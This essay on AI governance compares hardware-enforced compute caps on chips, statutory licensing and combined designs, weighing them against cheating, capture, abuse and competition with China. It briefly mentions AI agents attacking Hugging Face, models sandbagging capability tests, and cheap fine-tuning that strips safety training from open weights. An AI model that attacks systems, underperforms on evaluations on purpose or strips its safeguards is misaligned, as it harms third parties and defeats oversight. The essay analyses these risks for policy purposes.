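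### Rules in code leave no room for judgement

People argued about rules built into technology long before modern AI. In *The Constitution of Code*, Lessig, a law professor, contrasts law, which threatens punishment afterwards, with architecture, which constrains people directly, as a brick wall stops them from seeing through it. He adds in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that people write the code and choose what it permits. Keeping the government out therefore leaves the choice to programmers and the companies that employ them.

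*Regulation by Design* (Prifti, Morley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 174 articles on using the design of technology to regulate behaviour. One of its examples is the speed bump, which slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver, whereas a police officer can wave the ambulance through. The AI equivalent might be a health agency that needs one very large training run during an epidemic but whose chips stop at a built-in cap.

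The legal scholar Karen Yeung worries that rules built into technology restrict people's autonomy. Other critics argue that they interfere with the rule of law. They could do so by preventing anyone from breaking a rule openly and then asking a court to strike it down. Autonomy is less of a concern for a cap on training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, because the cap would constrain a few large companies rather than individuals.

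Designers of a rigid rule still exercise discretion, but they do so in advance, when they turn a broad aim into something a machine can measure. Prifti and colleagues describe virtual copies of wind turbines that help people make decisions about the real ones. The designers had reduced everything to do with the landscape to one theme, "visual impact", and this affected the decisions. Designers of a chip cap similarly reduce "dangerous AI" to a number of operations, and courts may lack the expertise to question that choice.

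### The case for external control

People can revise an external rule without replacing any hardware. Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, according to The Decoder, officials would review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace training compute with measures of capability. A company could appeal a regulator's decision in court.

A regulator's general power to block unsafe models also covers dangers that nobody listed in advance. A chip that counts operations would not have detected OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, but a regulator with that power could have acted once it learned of the attack.

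Laws can also hold particular people responsible. Keep the Future Human proposes strict liability, which applies whether or not the developer was careless, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. In some cases executives would face personal criminal liability. This would give them a reason to prevent harms that no rule describes, whereas a company whose only obligation is to stay under a cap has no further duty once its chips stop at that cap.

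All of this requires someone to notice the problem and act on it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not think the companies can do this. Karpf argues that a race for customers and investment among a few unconstrained companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and notes that Anthropic, which is proposing how to slow the race, is currently winning it.

The two approaches differ less when chips accept updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installs new firmware every three months or so. Officials could then revise a built-in limit almost as easily as a regulation, but its quality would depend on the judgement of whoever signs the updates.

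### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model. The same persuasive email can be used for marketing or phishing, depending on who sends it and what link they attach, and the model that writes it lacks that information. They would therefore put most defences where the harm would occur, for example in email filters.

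Petrie and colleagues concede the same point about hardware. When a user runs a search for security flaws in a program, the chip cannot detect whether the user intends to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses by the computation itself, but no chip can do so when the two computations are identical.

The argument that built-in limits ignore context is strong for writing and coding, which have many honest uses, but weaker for detailed instructions for making a pathogen, which have very few. It also has less force against a ceiling on overall capability, because people who want one mainly fear losing control of the system, whatever its user intended. The argument doesn't favour external controls in general either, since a licence based only on tests of the model also ignores context.

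### Concentration of power

Ansari observes that the hardware mechanisms with the greatest power to verify and enforce also raise the most severe political objections. A government that can remotely stop a dangerous training run can stop any other run the same way. Because the United States and a few other countries dominate chip production, countries that import chips would depend on their goodwill. Ansari also warns that established AI firms might capture the system, and that officials might use it against academic and open-source research.

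In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency tried something similar with the Clipper chip, which had a hardware backdoor that let agencies with legal authority access people's voice messages. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), worries about privacy and leaks kept the chip from wide use. The paper adds that even an honest monitoring agency would be a target for hackers, who could use it to disrupt legitimate AI work.

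Their first safeguard is to exempt most hardware. Advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule for those chips need not cover phones or laptops. They also recommend judicial review, public consultation on new rules, and chips that reject any update unless several countries have approved it.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" in a global system, but point out that a version of FlexHEG that only verified claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. That is an advantage over an enforced cap, although a government could still punish people for what the chips reveal.

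If five states must all sign every update, any one of them can block an urgent security fix, but if three signatures are enough, three allied states can rewrite the rules. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether a few key states or a large majority should sign.

Doing nothing would also leave power unevenly spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters and China about 15%. For most other countries, open-weight models are among the few ways to get advanced AI without depending on a foreign cloud company. Gomes argues that restricting those models without offering an alternative would push people towards channels that nobody can audit.

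### One aim, three designs

Suppose governments agree that nobody should train a model above a certain level until adequate safeguards exist, and they set the level at 10^26 operations. They could enforce it in three ways:

- **Chip cap.** Every new AI chip has a guarantee processor that counts the operations in a training run, adds them up across chips, and stops the run at 10^26. Governments raise the cap with a firmware update once they agree that safeguards are ready.
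- **Statute.** A developer must get a licence before going above 10^26. It has to show the regulator its safeguards, admit inspectors, and pay a large fine if it breaks the rule.
- **Both.** The statute sets the rule and the right of appeal. The chips stop at 10^26 until the regulator sends a signed licence.

Only the statute could take effect soon, because no dedicated chip design has a working prototype and one is unlikely to be in enough chips before the 2030s.

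| Case | Chip cap | Statute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Stops the run in time, but may stop harmless runs too | Usually comes to light afterwards, and the regulator can be lenient | Stops the run, and an official can release it |
| Cheating company | Must break the hardware or find chips without it | Must deceive inspectors and keep its staff quiet | Must do both, unless it has enough old chips |
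| Person altering open weights | Almost no effect | Punishment after harm, if anyone finds the person | Little better than the statute |
| Rival state | Binds only the chips it buys | No effect | Binds only the chips it buys, unless a treaty adds more |
| Captured regulator | Little effect while the cap stays fixed | Friends get licences, but challengers can still train and go to court | Friends get licences, and the chips stop everyone else |
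| Abusive government | Can stop computing quickly if it controls the updates | Has to act through officials and courts | Can stop computing quickly, unless several parties hold the keys |

Suppose a developer forgets to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, and its training run is heading for 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The chips would stop the run before it passed the limit, but false alarms would be a nuisance. If a fault stopped each chip once in ten years, a cluster of 32,000 chips would have about nine stoppages a day. Under the statute, the developer might finish a model above the limit before anyone noticed the error, though the regulator could take into account that it was an accident.

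A company could cheat by using some of the millions of chips made before the rule. It could also train a model to just below the cap and present the rest of the training as a new project, so the chips would have to track where each set of weights came from. They would also have to count every stage of training. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that pretraining made up 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to make up 7% by late 2026.

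A fixed cap also allows more capable systems as training methods improve, even if everyone complies. A statute can address this by defining its threshold in terms of capability, but testers would then have to rule out sandbagging.

None of the three designs stops a person who alters open weights. Gomes cites research in which ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. This takes far less computing than any cap allows. European guidelines don't cover this case either, because they place duties only on people who modify a model significantly. The best time to act is before release, when a statute could make the developer test tampered versions of its model. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights so that they run only on approved chips, which would help, but the model would no longer be open.

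**Rival state.** An American statute has no force in China, and a limit built into exported chips lasts only until a state laboratory breaks it or the country makes enough chips of its own. A mutual agreement would hold only if both sides gained by keeping it. Petrie and colleagues model such an agreement and find it stable under three conditions. A state that cheats must have at most a 75% chance of winning the race before others respond, states must see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they must value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

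A simple bet shows roughly how these figures fit together. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. Cheating is then worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

so there is almost nothing to gain. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2. Fast verification therefore matters even if nobody can physically stop the cheat.

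The combined design does worst when the regulator is captured. Under a statute alone, a start-up that a biased regulator has turned down can train its model anyway and argue its case in court. If the chips also require a licence, the start-up cannot train while it waits for a hearing. Deadlines for decisions, published reasons for every refusal, and judges with the power to order a licence would reduce the problem.

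A government that controlled the updates could abuse that power by cutting off a company it disliked, or a whole country, within one update cycle. O'Gara and colleagues note that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add to their surveillance. This argument is less reassuring about the power to switch off computing, which most governments do not have.

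### The China objection

Many Americans object to limits of either kind, arguing that China would not observe them. Amodei partly agrees. Qian quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei therefore supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

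Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the proposal. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

The strength of the objection depends on the size of the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gathers the main estimates. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes about half of that gap.

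ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Chinese laboratories also benefit from cheaper training materials that American companies paid to develop, and from methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without American models to follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

By a rough calculation from these figures, each doubling of computing power adds about 3.25 months of lead, since a factor of sixteen is four doublings. If American companies gave up half their computing power and China gained as much as before from following them, the lead would fall from about 6.5 months to 3.25. Giving up three-quarters would erase it. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

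Delaying releases might put American companies at less of a disadvantage. If they kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might barely change. But the American companies would keep making progress, so a delay would not keep models below an agreed level until safeguards exist.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead may not allow that much time. On the estimates above, Chinese laboratories working alone would reach a given level about 13 months after American ones would at full speed. A one-year delay would leave the American laboratories about a month ahead, and a two-year delay would put them about 11 months behind.

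The estimates are uncertain. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and seven months is an average, so the best Chinese models may be closer. If the lead were three months, giving up half the computing power would erase it. However, ChinaTalk adds about two months to its estimate of the lead because American companies often keep their best models private.

The lead could also grow. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting attempts to extract it have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. But anyone coding with Claude can still see what it does at each step, and resellers offer access to customers in China. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from American models in this kind of coding, which is also the skill most useful for hacking and for building better AI.

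Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead over China would be enough. The people Qian asked in Washington had no clear answer, and without one, people can use "but China" to block any regulation indefinitely. Qian also finds that some of the advantages people attribute to China matter little in the short term. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

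The objection is strongest against a long, unilateral American limit, whether written into a statute or built into chips. It is much weaker against requirements such as independent testing and embedded evaluators, which take far less computing power away from development. Legislators could answer Qian's question by writing a law that relaxes the limits if independent measurements put the lead below, say, four months.

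### Proposals that combine the two

Keep the Future Human proposes four measures. Developers would report the computation used for every model above 10^25 operations, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and later with signed figures from the chips. Hard caps, enforced partly by the chips, would block the most extreme systems. Strict liability would come early, because companies are already liable for the damage they cause and legislators could clarify that law without waiting for detailed standards. Tiered licences would follow, and the most capable systems would need safety guarantees before development began.

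A developer could escape the strictest liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or unable to act on its own. This gives companies a reason to build in limits that the law does not require. The problem of proving that an ability is absent would remain, but the developer would have to supply the proof.

Petrie and colleagues would combine chips with on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The chips would allow precise checks without revealing secrets. People would supply context a chip lacks, such as whether a project is military, and intelligence agencies could look for misuse too small for chip rules to cover. Most of these human methods could start sooner than the chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that these methods might make FlexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough.

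They also suggest introducing the hardware in stages. Early versions would adapt the confidential-computing features that businesses already buy, and governments would first require them in data centres abroad that handle export-controlled chips or models. Later, international rules would rely on these systems until experts from rival states had reviewed the design in detail and an internationally approved version could replace it. By the time the international rules began, engineers would have found many of the flaws, but millions of ordinary chips would already be in use.

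Gomes matches five dangers of open-weight models to four layers of protection: hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. Chips could log training runs, but the logs would not make anyone accountable for the results. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful but has little effect on people who are not in business. Gomes would allow wide release of model weights and put the main technical controls on the computers that run them, overseen by an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those controls would not reach the home computers that already run smaller open models.

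Amodei's five principles include almost no limits built into AI systems. Embedded evaluators would check whether companies kept their commitments, and a regulator could block a model, but these limits would end if a later government dismissed the regulator. However, they could take effect years before any chip cap, and the evaluators' records of real training runs would help engineers decide what a chip should count.
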